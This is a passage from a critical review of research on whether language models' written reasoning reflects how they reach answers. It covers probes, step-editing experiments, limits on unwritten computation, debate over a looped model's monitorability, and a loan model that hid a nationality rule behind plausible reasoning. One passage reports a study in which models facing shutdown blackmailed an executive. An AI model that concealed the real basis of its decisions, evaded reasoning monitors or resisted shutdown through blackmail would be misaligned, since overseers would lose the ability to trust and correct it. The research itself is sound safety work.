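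Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine smaller open models on seven sets of problems in maths, logic, planning and science. They compared when the correct answer could be detected in the model's activations with when it appeared in its written reasoning. To detect it, they used the logit lens, which takes activations from partway through the network and turns them into word probabilities using the model's own output stage. They count the model as committed when the correct answer has a probability above 30%, and the text as having reached the answer when it has appeared there.

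Suppose a response has ten steps, the internal signal passes 30% at step 3, and the text first gives the answer at step 8. The two differ on steps 3 to 7, so they match on half the steps. In the study, the average match was 61.9%. Li and colleagues' detectors flagged 168,302 mismatches, and in 58.0% of these the internal signal barely moved while the text continued. They call these steps "confabulated", but say the term refers only to the timing and doesn't mean the steps served no purpose.

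That qualification matters because a text that states its conclusion only at the end scores badly even if every line is accurate. The measure also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a model firmly committed to a wrong answer looks uncommitted. And a text that mentions the right option while listing the choices may count as having reached the answer. Li and colleagues tested whether the signal affects the output by removing the answer's direction from the activations. Up to 55% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but that figure comes from 20 questions and the edit strength with the largest effect.

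In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a single question in depth. A user wants to get a car washed at a place 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Reasoning at length before answering hardly helped. In one run the model wrote "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe", then moved on without settling where the car was.

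To see whether the answer was present before Qwen wrote it, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. The oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs when given activations from immediately before the recommendation, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text such as recipes and arithmetic. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. Even when its input included the written recommendation to walk, it was right in 11 of 16 runs when asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but in only 2 when asked what answer the model would give.

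Six of the 22 runs ended with "drive", and the oracle read "walk" in five of those too. Jo suggests that walking is Qwen's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But the oracle took these readings just before Qwen recommended driving, so if it had been reading a settled answer, Qwen should have answered "walk". The oracle may have detected that walking was the obvious suggestion, not what Qwen was about to answer. Jo rightly calls the evidence from activations preliminary, since it covers one question, one model and few runs.

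### Is an early answer a settled answer?

R1's Python answer and Qwen's few correct runs suggest that an answer can be readable and still change. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found this on a larger scale in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut the reasoning of three open models after every sentence and forced an answer each time. The models often gave one or more confident answers that they later dropped. Confidence in the final answer then jumped, usually at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B, the largest jump on competition maths was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

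They call this point the commitment boundary and describe the reasoning after it as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer. That is a little too strong, because the later reasoning still affected some of gpt-oss-20b's answers. When they corrupted half of the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed, compared with 73% when they corrupted half of the numbers before it.

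The studies also disagree about when early answers are most common. Boppana and colleagues found them most often on easy questions. Li and colleagues found large differences between sets of problems, with some of the worst agreement on a planning task where written reasoning helped a great deal. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered most. Google's Gemma 4 typically settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues left out every case that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which is where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text.

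A model that is already confident of an answer may have good reason to keep reasoning, for example to check it. Goodfire accepts that this may be rational if only accuracy counts, and says that the word "performative" isn't an accusation of deception. Training rewards R1 for correct answers, and that reward doesn't require it to tell the reader promptly how sure it is. R1's text on the history question doesn't mention how confident the model was. Whether the text is also false depends on how literally one takes "recall the term", since people write such things about terms they know well.

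Because R1 answers most MMLU questions correctly, a probe could predict its final choice by detecting any trace in the activations of which option is correct, even if R1 doesn't use that trace to choose. Forced answering avoids this problem because R1 picks the option itself, but the answer it gives when interrupted may be only its best guess so far.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a model uses the information a probe reads from its activations. They studied five small models without R1's special training in reasoning. The models judged, for example, whether a sentence about sport was plausible or whether a story contained an anachronism. A probe read the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. Its score was how often it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance. It scored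 above 0.9 on most tasks, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved the models' accuracy most.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In one case the model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then accepted a sentence it had previously rejected. In others it listed true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. So the direction the probe found influences the answer, at least in these models.

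It is less clear that the steering changed an early decision. Cox and colleagues kept steering until the model had written its final answer, which they acknowledge may only have biased the last word. The models' early answers were also easy to overturn. On the anachronism task, every model changed more than half of its answers when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a misleading argument. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probe worked to some extent, but steering mostly failed. This leaves a gap in the case against R1's reasoning, because none of Boppana and colleagues' three methods alters R1's activations.

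The evidence does support the narrower claim that on many recall questions, R1's final answer can't have first come from the written steps, because R1 could give that answer before it wrote any reasoning. The steps may still have confirmed the answer, and in some responses they would have changed it.

### How much a model can compute without writing

A model can answer a recall question early because it can look up the answer in one forward pass, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Longer problems are harder to fit into one pass because most language models are transformers, in which information moves up through a fixed series of layers. At later tokens, the model can use what it computed for earlier ones, but only at the same layer or a higher one. To get a result from the top layer back to the bottom, it has to write a token and read it in again. A calculation with too many steps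 for one pass, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure called opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. They break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and count only those that must happen one after another. Adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of two, because a machine can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

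They work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1), adds them up (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them up (2), for a depth of 3.

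The total is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives a depth of at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest, at their maximum text lengths. The true depths could be lower, since there may be a shorter way to compute the same thing. Doubling the text length adds only 20 to the depth of the largest model.

The figure measures how much unwritten reasoning a model's design permits, and a model may use far less. It also depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat ordinary tokens as readable because the model learned to use them from human writing, though they warn that heavy training for correct answers could weaken that link. A low depth limits how much the model can work out between one written token and the next, but it doesn't make the text faithful.

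Some designs remove most of the limit. Instead of writing words, a model could feed its final activations back in as the next "thought". If nobody can read those activations, the chain continues through every step, and Redwood Research calculates its depth as the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of steps. By its count, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, but even fairly small models that feed back their activations could go far beyond that.

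### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth is a milder change. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers more than once before it produces the next token. Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends each token through the same 22 blocks of layers twice. It has an effective depth of 44 blocks but stores the weights for only 22. Opaque depth rises with the number of loops. Running all of Gemma 3 4B twice would raise its limit from 6,206 to about 12,400, slightly above the 27B model's.

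In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looping, in GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" and said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". His statement leaves open whether Astra uses looping. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some, but notes that adding ordinary layers would also fit the statement. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, Kahn (2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

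Looping gives a model more computation before each token, but the model can still write out its reasoning. Kahn's claim that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer is therefore not true of looped models in general.

Several critics whom Kahn interviewed or quoted were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Steven Adler, also formerly of OpenAI, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a more specific concern from Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true even if Astra had a "dial" for depth, currently set low, that OpenAI could easily turn up. Huginn, an earlier research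 model, was trained with up to 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards.

The main reply is that a model's depth matters more than whether it comes from separate layers or repeated ones. On this view, 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, and nobody raised an alarm about models that were somewhat deeper than GPT-4. The larger looped models that researchers have described also use few loops. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs its layers four times, and Loopie, the largest so far, runs them twice. This suggests that dozens of loops may not be worth the extra compute, although nobody has published a test at Astra's scale. Even doubling the depth is significant, however, because open models have deepened so slowly that Redwood Research equates a doubling with years of ordinary growth.

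*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* questions whether a limit per token is enough. Models store intermediate results for each token so that later tokens can use them. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but stores the results of only five, so that the sixth loop overwrites the first. When the model begins the first loop for the next token, it can read what it computed in the sixth loop for the previous one. A chain of hidden computation could then continue across tokens and grow with the length of the answer, even if the written words were filler. Huginn's designers described a storage scheme of this kind, but there is no direct evidence that Astra uses one.

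The same post reports a test of OpenAI's models on long strings of simple calculations, with written reasoning switched off. Measured by the number of steps at which a model succeeded half the time, Astra did about four times as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best, and seven times as well as GPT-4. Some of the lead came from shortcuts that predict the result without doing every step, but Astra still did about three times as well as the other models on versions designed to block the shortcuts. A reader therefore can't infer from "within a factor of two" that Astra's unwritten reasoning is only about twice as capable. The result doesn't contradict Pachocki, since better training could help a model do more with the same depth.

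OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes this to more intelligent models rather than changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but thinks greater depth could have contributed significantly. To judge between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how many loops Astra runs (if any), what it stores between tokens, and whether Pachocki's figure covers one token or a whole answer.

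## Altered steps: does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

To test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers can cut the reasoning short or put a mistake into it, then check whether the answer changes. If changing a step changes the answer, the answer depends on that step. This test is more direct than a probe, which can't show whether the written reasoning affected the answer.

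### Cuts and planted mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried both on a 175-billion-parameter chat model. In one question, 30% of a fictional people called the Huhulians own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have four or more. The model had to work out what percentage of all Huhulians have four or more. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose option D, 7.2%. The researchers then had another model put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, changing the 24% to 20%. The chat model continued from the altered sentence, got 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose C, 4.67%.

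The mistake changed the model's answer to 4.67%. The paper says the model picked the option closest to its result of 6%, but 7.2% is slightly closer. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had affected all of its arithmetic.

To score each set of questions, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or mistake, and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0.44 means, roughly, that the answer changed in 44% of cases, averaged over all positions. These are five of the eight sets:

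| Questions | Score, reasoning cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| Logic from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88%, 90% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

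On the science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer however its reasoning was altered. Its reasoning often changed its answers to the logic questions but barely made them more accurate.

On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. This slightly overstates the result, which shows that the larger model needed its reasoning less. Someone who can do a sum in their head may still write out the working correctly. The researchers accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful, and that they had no separate record of the model's real process to check against.

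### One altered number

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, looked at single steps. They had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers in writing, a task easy enough that it might not need the writing at all. They put the working for 256 sums into one fixed format and changed one number at a time. Here is part of the working for 111 + 435, with and without a change:

| | Ordinary working | Altered working |
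|---|---|---|
| First step | 111 + 400 = 511 | 111 + 400 = 511 |
| Start of the second step | 511 + 30 = | 611 + 30 = |
| Next number if the model uses what is written there | 541 | 641 |
| Next number if it gets the value from somewhere else | 541 | 541 |

The ordinary working can't distinguish the two possibilities, because both give 541. With the alteration, they give different numbers.

Across the five steps the researchers tested, the model's next number followed the alteration 39.3% of the time on average. Near the end of the working, the model only has to copy the total, 546, into the sentence that states the sum. When the researchers changed the total, the model copied the changed number about half the time and wrote the original one otherwise. They conclude that at least half the time, the model had already determined the answer independently of the chain of thought. The test doesn't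 show that, because the earlier steps were intact and the model could have got 546 from the line 541 + 5, which is also part of its written reasoning.

The number 511 appears twice in the working, as the result of the first step and at the start of the second. In tests reported in an appendix to the paper, changing only the first copy altered the next sum in 9.4% of cases, changing only the second altered it in 21.1%, and changing both altered it every time. Similarly, the answer given to the user never changed when the researchers altered only the last written copy of the total, but it changed in 99.2% of cases when they altered the last two.

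When the two copies agree, gpt-oss-20b uses that value in the next sum, even though 111 + 400 is not 611. When they disagree, it usually gets the right value from somewhere else, probably the two numbers in the question. The model may still be relying on its written reasoning, since a careful person who found two versions of a figure in their notes would also go back to the question, but would use the notes the rest of the time. Kang and colleagues would instead call the model's behavior a clear case of justifying an answer it already has.

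### Four reactions to a mistake

In a second experiment, the researchers altered a number and let the model write the rest of its reasoning freely. Two people sorted 60 of the results into four kinds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then sorted all 3,072:

| Reaction | What the model does | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carries the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
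| Recovery | Adds an unusual step that makes up for the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Reasons with the error, then gives the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 results came from only five sums, and the 3.3% is two of them, so the percentages in that column are rough.

Kang and colleagues take correction and follow-through as signs of real reasoning, and recovery and override as signs that the model is justifying an answer it already has. The case is strongest for override. In one example, the model's steps give 601 as the sum of 148 and 753, but it then writes "So the sum is 901?" The correct answer, 901, can't have come from the lines just before it.

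Recovery is less convincing evidence that the model already knew the answer. In the paper's example, the model is adding 175 to 252, but its first step has been altered to add 500 instead of 100. It continues by subtracting 325. Since 500 − 325 = 175, this is an odd but correct way to add 175, and the model could write it without knowing that the total is 427. The researchers acknowledge that corrections are ambiguous too. The model may have noticed that a line of arithmetic was wrong, or only that the line conflicted with an answer it already had.

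The scoring that Lanham and colleagues used can misclassify a model that corrects a mistake. Such a model ends with its original answer, so the score counts it as ignoring its reasoning, while a model that follows the mistake through to a new answer counts as using it, although both may have read their reasoning closely.

Models also differ in how often they openly correct errors in their reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results on school maths problems with an error planted in the reasoning. Models in the R1 family reached the right answer without correcting the error in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in under 6%. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases. When a planted error leaves the answer unchanged, the written reasoning may therefore either include an explicit correction or contradict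 the answer.

### How an edit changes the process

gpt-oss-20b may take a number from somewhere other than the written working only when the written copy looks wrong. If so, editing that copy can't show where the model gets the number when the copy is correct. Kang and colleagues tested this possibility inside the network, using the second step of the working (611 + 30 in the example).

First, they left the text unchanged and swapped in the altered number's activations at a single layer. The model mostly used the altered number when they did this between layers 5 and 19, and mostly kept to the original when they did it earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers detect that something doesn't fit, which leaves the model time to get its information from elsewhere. An alteration in the middle layers comes after that check, and one in the last layers comes too late to affect the result.

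They then recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other sums with normal working and imposed them on the runs with an altered number. The model now followed the alteration 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it used its own attention patterns. (The rate for corrections was also 73.3%, by coincidence.) As a control, they imposed patterns recorded from runs with altered working, and the model followed the alteration 14.7% of the time. Imposing patterns from other runs is therefore not enough by itself to make the model follow alterations.

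The researchers conclude that altering a step can change the mechanism they are trying to measure. The 21.1% figure is probably a large underestimate of how much the second step depends on the written 511 when nothing has been edited. If the model overrides an edited step, it may still have relied on that step before the edit made it look wrong.

For most other steps, normal attention patterns also made the model follow alterations more often, but the effect was smaller. For the step that copies the total, they made the model follow alterations less often. The researchers suspect that imposing the patterns damages some of the model's mechanisms, so this test may not show exactly how the model normally works either. They also studied only one kind of problem. With other prompts, and with a small model trained to imitate R1, the model followed the alteration almost always or almost never for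 most steps.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in a test with no arithmetic. The researchers gave four open models a fictional office in which an AI system about to be shut down could blackmail the executive responsible. Into reasoning that led to blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning had little effect. The researchers then had the model itself write many possible next sentences and picked ones with the same kind of meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode the handwritten sentences, which didn't fit what came before. The model's own sentences may also have been better arguments because they addressed the actual situation. Under either explanation, a handwritten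 edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning.

Deleting a sentence isn't simple either, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues regenerated the reasoning repeatedly until the idea stayed out. Statements that the AI's own survival came first disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although a reader would naturally take self-preservation as the motive. Plans, such as a decision to email the executive a threat, had more effect. The researchers add that this doesn't rule out self-preservation playing a part inside the models without appearing in the text.

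### Harder questions

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) used the small model Gemma-2-9B to study when models follow a mistake in their reasoning. They began with 7,691 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had Gemma continue from there, which produced 21,238 new answers. Some alterations changed a number or an operation. Others changed the wording, for example by confidently asserting a wrong option or reversing a conclusion.

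| Questions | Gemma's usual accuracy | Alteration led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions, the more often Gemma followed the error. But the researchers had altered numbers in the school maths and wording in the other two sets, so the kind of alteration could have caused the difference. They therefore tried both kinds on school maths and on one of the difficult tasks, arithmetic with many steps:

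| | School maths | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number altered | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Wording altered | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of alteration did more damage on the harder task. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of alteration for 0.8%. The second figure understates the importance of the kind of alteration, which made the difference between 18.6% and 64.5% on multistep arithmetic. On two other tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, altered numbers did slightly less damage than altered wording. A changed number probably does the most harm when the rest of the problem depends on it.

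The best evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from comparing subjects within the exam questions, which all share one format and one set of alterations. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

The size of the increase is less certain. Two people labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations by hand. In the randomly drawn part of this sample, they found that Gemma had followed the error in none of the school maths cases, 15% of the exam questions and 24% of the difficult tasks. The study's own labels gave 44% for the difficult tasks, partly because the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong when they were words or letters. The hand labels still show an increase, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

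When Gemma didn't follow the error, Jia and Mu checked whether it had corrected the error openly or passed over it silently. They used a language model to judge this, and as in the hint tests, the result depended heavily on the judge. Across four versions of the judge's prompt, the share of the same 15,336 continuations classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The human labels agreed best with a version that was strict about what counted as a correction.

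Factors other than difficulty also affect how often errors spread. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same overall pattern as Gemma, with errors spreading in 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% of cases on the three sets. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 followed errors in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on all three. Jia and Mu attribute the lower rates to its training in reasoning, which seems to have taught it to check its work.

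They conclude that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning for hard questions but not for easy ones. The experiments on gpt-oss-20b give reason to doubt the claim about easy questions. On an easy question, a model can quickly replace a step that looks wrong, so altering the step doesn't change the answer, even if the model relied on the original step. On a hard question, it may fail to notice or fix the mistake. The trend could therefore partly reflect how well a model recovers from errors rather than how much it normally relies on its reasoning.

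For some purposes, that is more useful to know. Jia and Mu point out that assistants increasingly receive text they didn't write, such as search results, retrieved documents and other AI systems' work. If that text contains a mistake, it matters whether the model will follow it.

### Which steps matter

A long chain of thought can contain hundreds of steps, and researchers disagree about which ones affect the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time in the reasoning of three small models, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's lead for the correct answer over its best rival shrank:

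loss = (lead with intact reasoning − lead with corrupted reasoning) ÷ size of the lead with intact reasoning × 100

If the lead fell from 4 to 1, for instance, the loss would be 75%. If it rose to 6, the loss would be −50%, meaning the corruption had made the model more confident of the correct answer. Gemma-2-9B averaged a loss of −52.5% on a set of logic puzzles, although it got 99% of them right.

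The researchers report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, after which further steps add little or even do harm. The horizon is the position where corrupting a step does the most damage. Their results fit this claim only loosely. On the logic puzzles, the horizon was the last of 16 steps for two of the three models, so no steps followed it. On school maths it was the fifth or sixth of eight steps, which fits the claim better. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their design, a small loss may mean either that the step didn't matter or that the steps before it were already enough.

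Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, found instead that later steps matter more on average. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its original answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes in confidence. If altering a step lowers the confidence from 90% to 80% in the first case and from 40% to 10% in the second, its score is half of 0.10 + 0.30, or 0.20. The second measurement is useful because the model can't recover the correct number from an earlier step.

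When Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese open model, worked through a set of competition maths problems, more than 30% of its steps scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. But they asked the model for its answer immediately after each step, and an early step in a long problem may leave it far from an answer whether or not the step is altered. Such a step would score almost zero even if twenty later steps built on it. This effect alone could make later steps look more important than early ones. There is better evidence of redundancy from Nemotron3-Super-120B, another open model, which kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps.

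The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. A horizon at 70% to 85% means that the most important step comes fairly late, which is roughly what Zhao and colleagues found. The findings differ mainly on the steps after that horizon.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered without altering any of them. They stopped a model after each step, had it finish its reasoning 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step is important if that share is clearly different before and after it. In one geometry problem, a small Qwen model wrote two sentences about possible mistakes in its work. The first, about whether the problem was set up correctly, didn't change the share. The second, about whether point A was in the wrong place, led to a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. The two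 sentences look much alike, so a reader would have little reason to think that only the second mattered.

Only about 2% of the steps a small Qwen model wrote without its reasoning mode were important. Language models asked to pick out these steps from the text did better than chance, but the best one scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that limit when the answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right. This may be partly because wrong answers often first appear in the last step, which is easy to spot.

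This measure can also miss necessary steps. If a model would always write some version of a necessary step, the step scores zero, because the model was going to reach the same answer anyway. Du and colleagues give the example of working out one part of a logical expression, where a different result might have led to a wrong answer. They accept this limitation because they want to find the steps that change the direction of the reasoning, but it means a low score can't show that the answer didn't depend on a step. Editing a step tests whether the answer would change if the step were different, while resampling tests whether writing the step made the answer more likely.

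### Load-bearing text can still mislead

Even a step that clearly affects the answer may not mean what it seems to mean. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each wipe. The person couldn't solve a long problem without the whiteboard, but might do several sums mentally between words or use a private shorthand, so someone watching could easily misread the board.

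They illustrate the point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is calculated from all the earlier ones. For example, 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. Suppose a program adds 10 to every number before writing it down, and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and then reports 42. If someone changes the 24 to 25, the program reports 44 instead. The answer therefore depends on the written 24, but a reader who takes it to mean 24 is mistaken, because it stands for 14. Even the ordinary sequence doesn't show the multiplication that produced it.

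The example shows that a model can depend on its written reasoning even when the text doesn't faithfully explain how it reached its answer. It doesn't show that models use codes like this. Levy and colleagues claim too much when they treat it as established that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. Lanham and colleagues looked for hidden codes by having another model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same on almost all of their tasks. In those cases, the model was probably helped by the meaning of the text, not its exact wording. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning.

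Researchers can also use an edit to test what a step means, by predicting the new result as well as checking that the old one changes. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies of 511 to 611, gpt-oss-20b always continued with 641, the sum of 611 and 30. So the model used the written number at its ordinary value in that step. But the text doesn't show how the model added 611 and 30. The written line would be the same whether the model carried digits or combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

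## Models taught a known rule, and models taught to report their internals

Researchers who test a model's stated reasons usually have no record of its true reasons to compare them with. They can create one by training the model to follow a rule they choose, and then check whether the model states that rule. They can also measure something inside the model and compare the measurement with the model's own account.

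### A hidden rule for approving loans

In 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, to decide on loan applications. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model wrote its reasoning and then recommended approval or rejection. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. Nothing in the training pushed the model to make its reasoning look good.

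After about 150 training steps, the recommendations matched this rule for about 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants, but the model's reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually just where the model summarised the application.

In one pair of loan applications that differed only in nationality, a 65-year-old administrator asked to borrow $5,000. The applicant earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. When the applicant was Canadian, the model wrote that the shortfall was too small to be a major concern and recommended approval. When the applicant was American, it wrote that the same shortfall made the risk of default relatively high and recommended rejection. Either response alone reads like an ordinary credit assessment.

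The reasoning still affected the recommendation. The researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application and kept the reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, although they now broke the rule. The reasoning often ended with a near-verdict, such as that the applicant would probably repay on time, which makes this result less surprising. When the researchers let the model add to the reasoning, 75% of the recommendations stayed the same. When they deleted the second half and let the model write a new one, only about 37% stayed the same. In one response the model added a sentence about the applicant's relatively high income, then approved a loan it had previously rejected.

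So nationality slanted the written reasoning, and that reasoning led to the recommendation. But it misled readers about why the model approved one applicant and rejected the other.

Chat models learn to avoid open discrimination, which could explain why this one never cited nationality. The researchers therefore also tried rules based on more acceptable attributes, such as education and occupation. The model learned nearly all of these rules, but for most attributes it still seldom cited the deciding one as its reason, and the rate changed little with training. The model cited an attribute slightly more often after training if, before training, responses that cited it were more likely to give the right recommendation. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes at least occasionally, so it can't teach a model to cite nationality if no response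 ever does.

The researchers call the whole study preliminary. The results for the other attributes are the least certain because they depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement of whether a text used an attribute as a reason. Under a rule that favoured applicants who spent more than they earned, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified that the reasoning cited net income. But it judged each response separately, so it couldn't detect that the tested model treated similar finances differently across applications.

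### Reporting learned weights

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) taught models more complicated rules and then asked the models about them directly. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained them further on examples) to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person faced a different kind of decision, such as choosing between condos, loans or holidays. The two options differed in five attributes, and the researchers picked random weights for how much each attribute mattered to that person.

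Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person gives natural light a weight of 3 and quiet surroundings a weight of 1. Condo A scores 2 points higher than condo B for light, and B scores 5 points higher than A for quiet. A gains 3 × 2 = 6 from light and B gains 1 × 5 = 5 from quiet, so the model should choose A. If the weight for light were 2, A would gain only 2 × 2 = 4, and the model should choose B.

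Training didn't give the models exactly the intended weights, so the researchers used each model's choices to estimate the weights it applied. They then asked the model to report its weights without showing it any of those choices. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights (0.54 squared). The reports were far from exact but still informative, and the models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the researchers had picked them at random.

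Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for some of the imaginary people. For the others, the correlations between the models' reported and actual decision weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation found when people report their own decision weights is about 0.80.

In the last experiment, the models made choices on behalf of 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had taught them. One question was which of two cereals Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, would prefer. Training on reports about the original 100 people raised the correlation for these new characters from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers conclude that the training improved the models' accounts of how they normally make decisions.

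Common sense is a more serious alternative explanation here, because Valjean's weights were not assigned at random. A model could infer what he would plausibly care about, choose on that basis, and make the same inference again when asked for the weights. The training may have mainly taught it how to turn such judgements into numbers. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses about the same choices would show how much of their accuracy requires self-knowledge.

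### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Loan approvals | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
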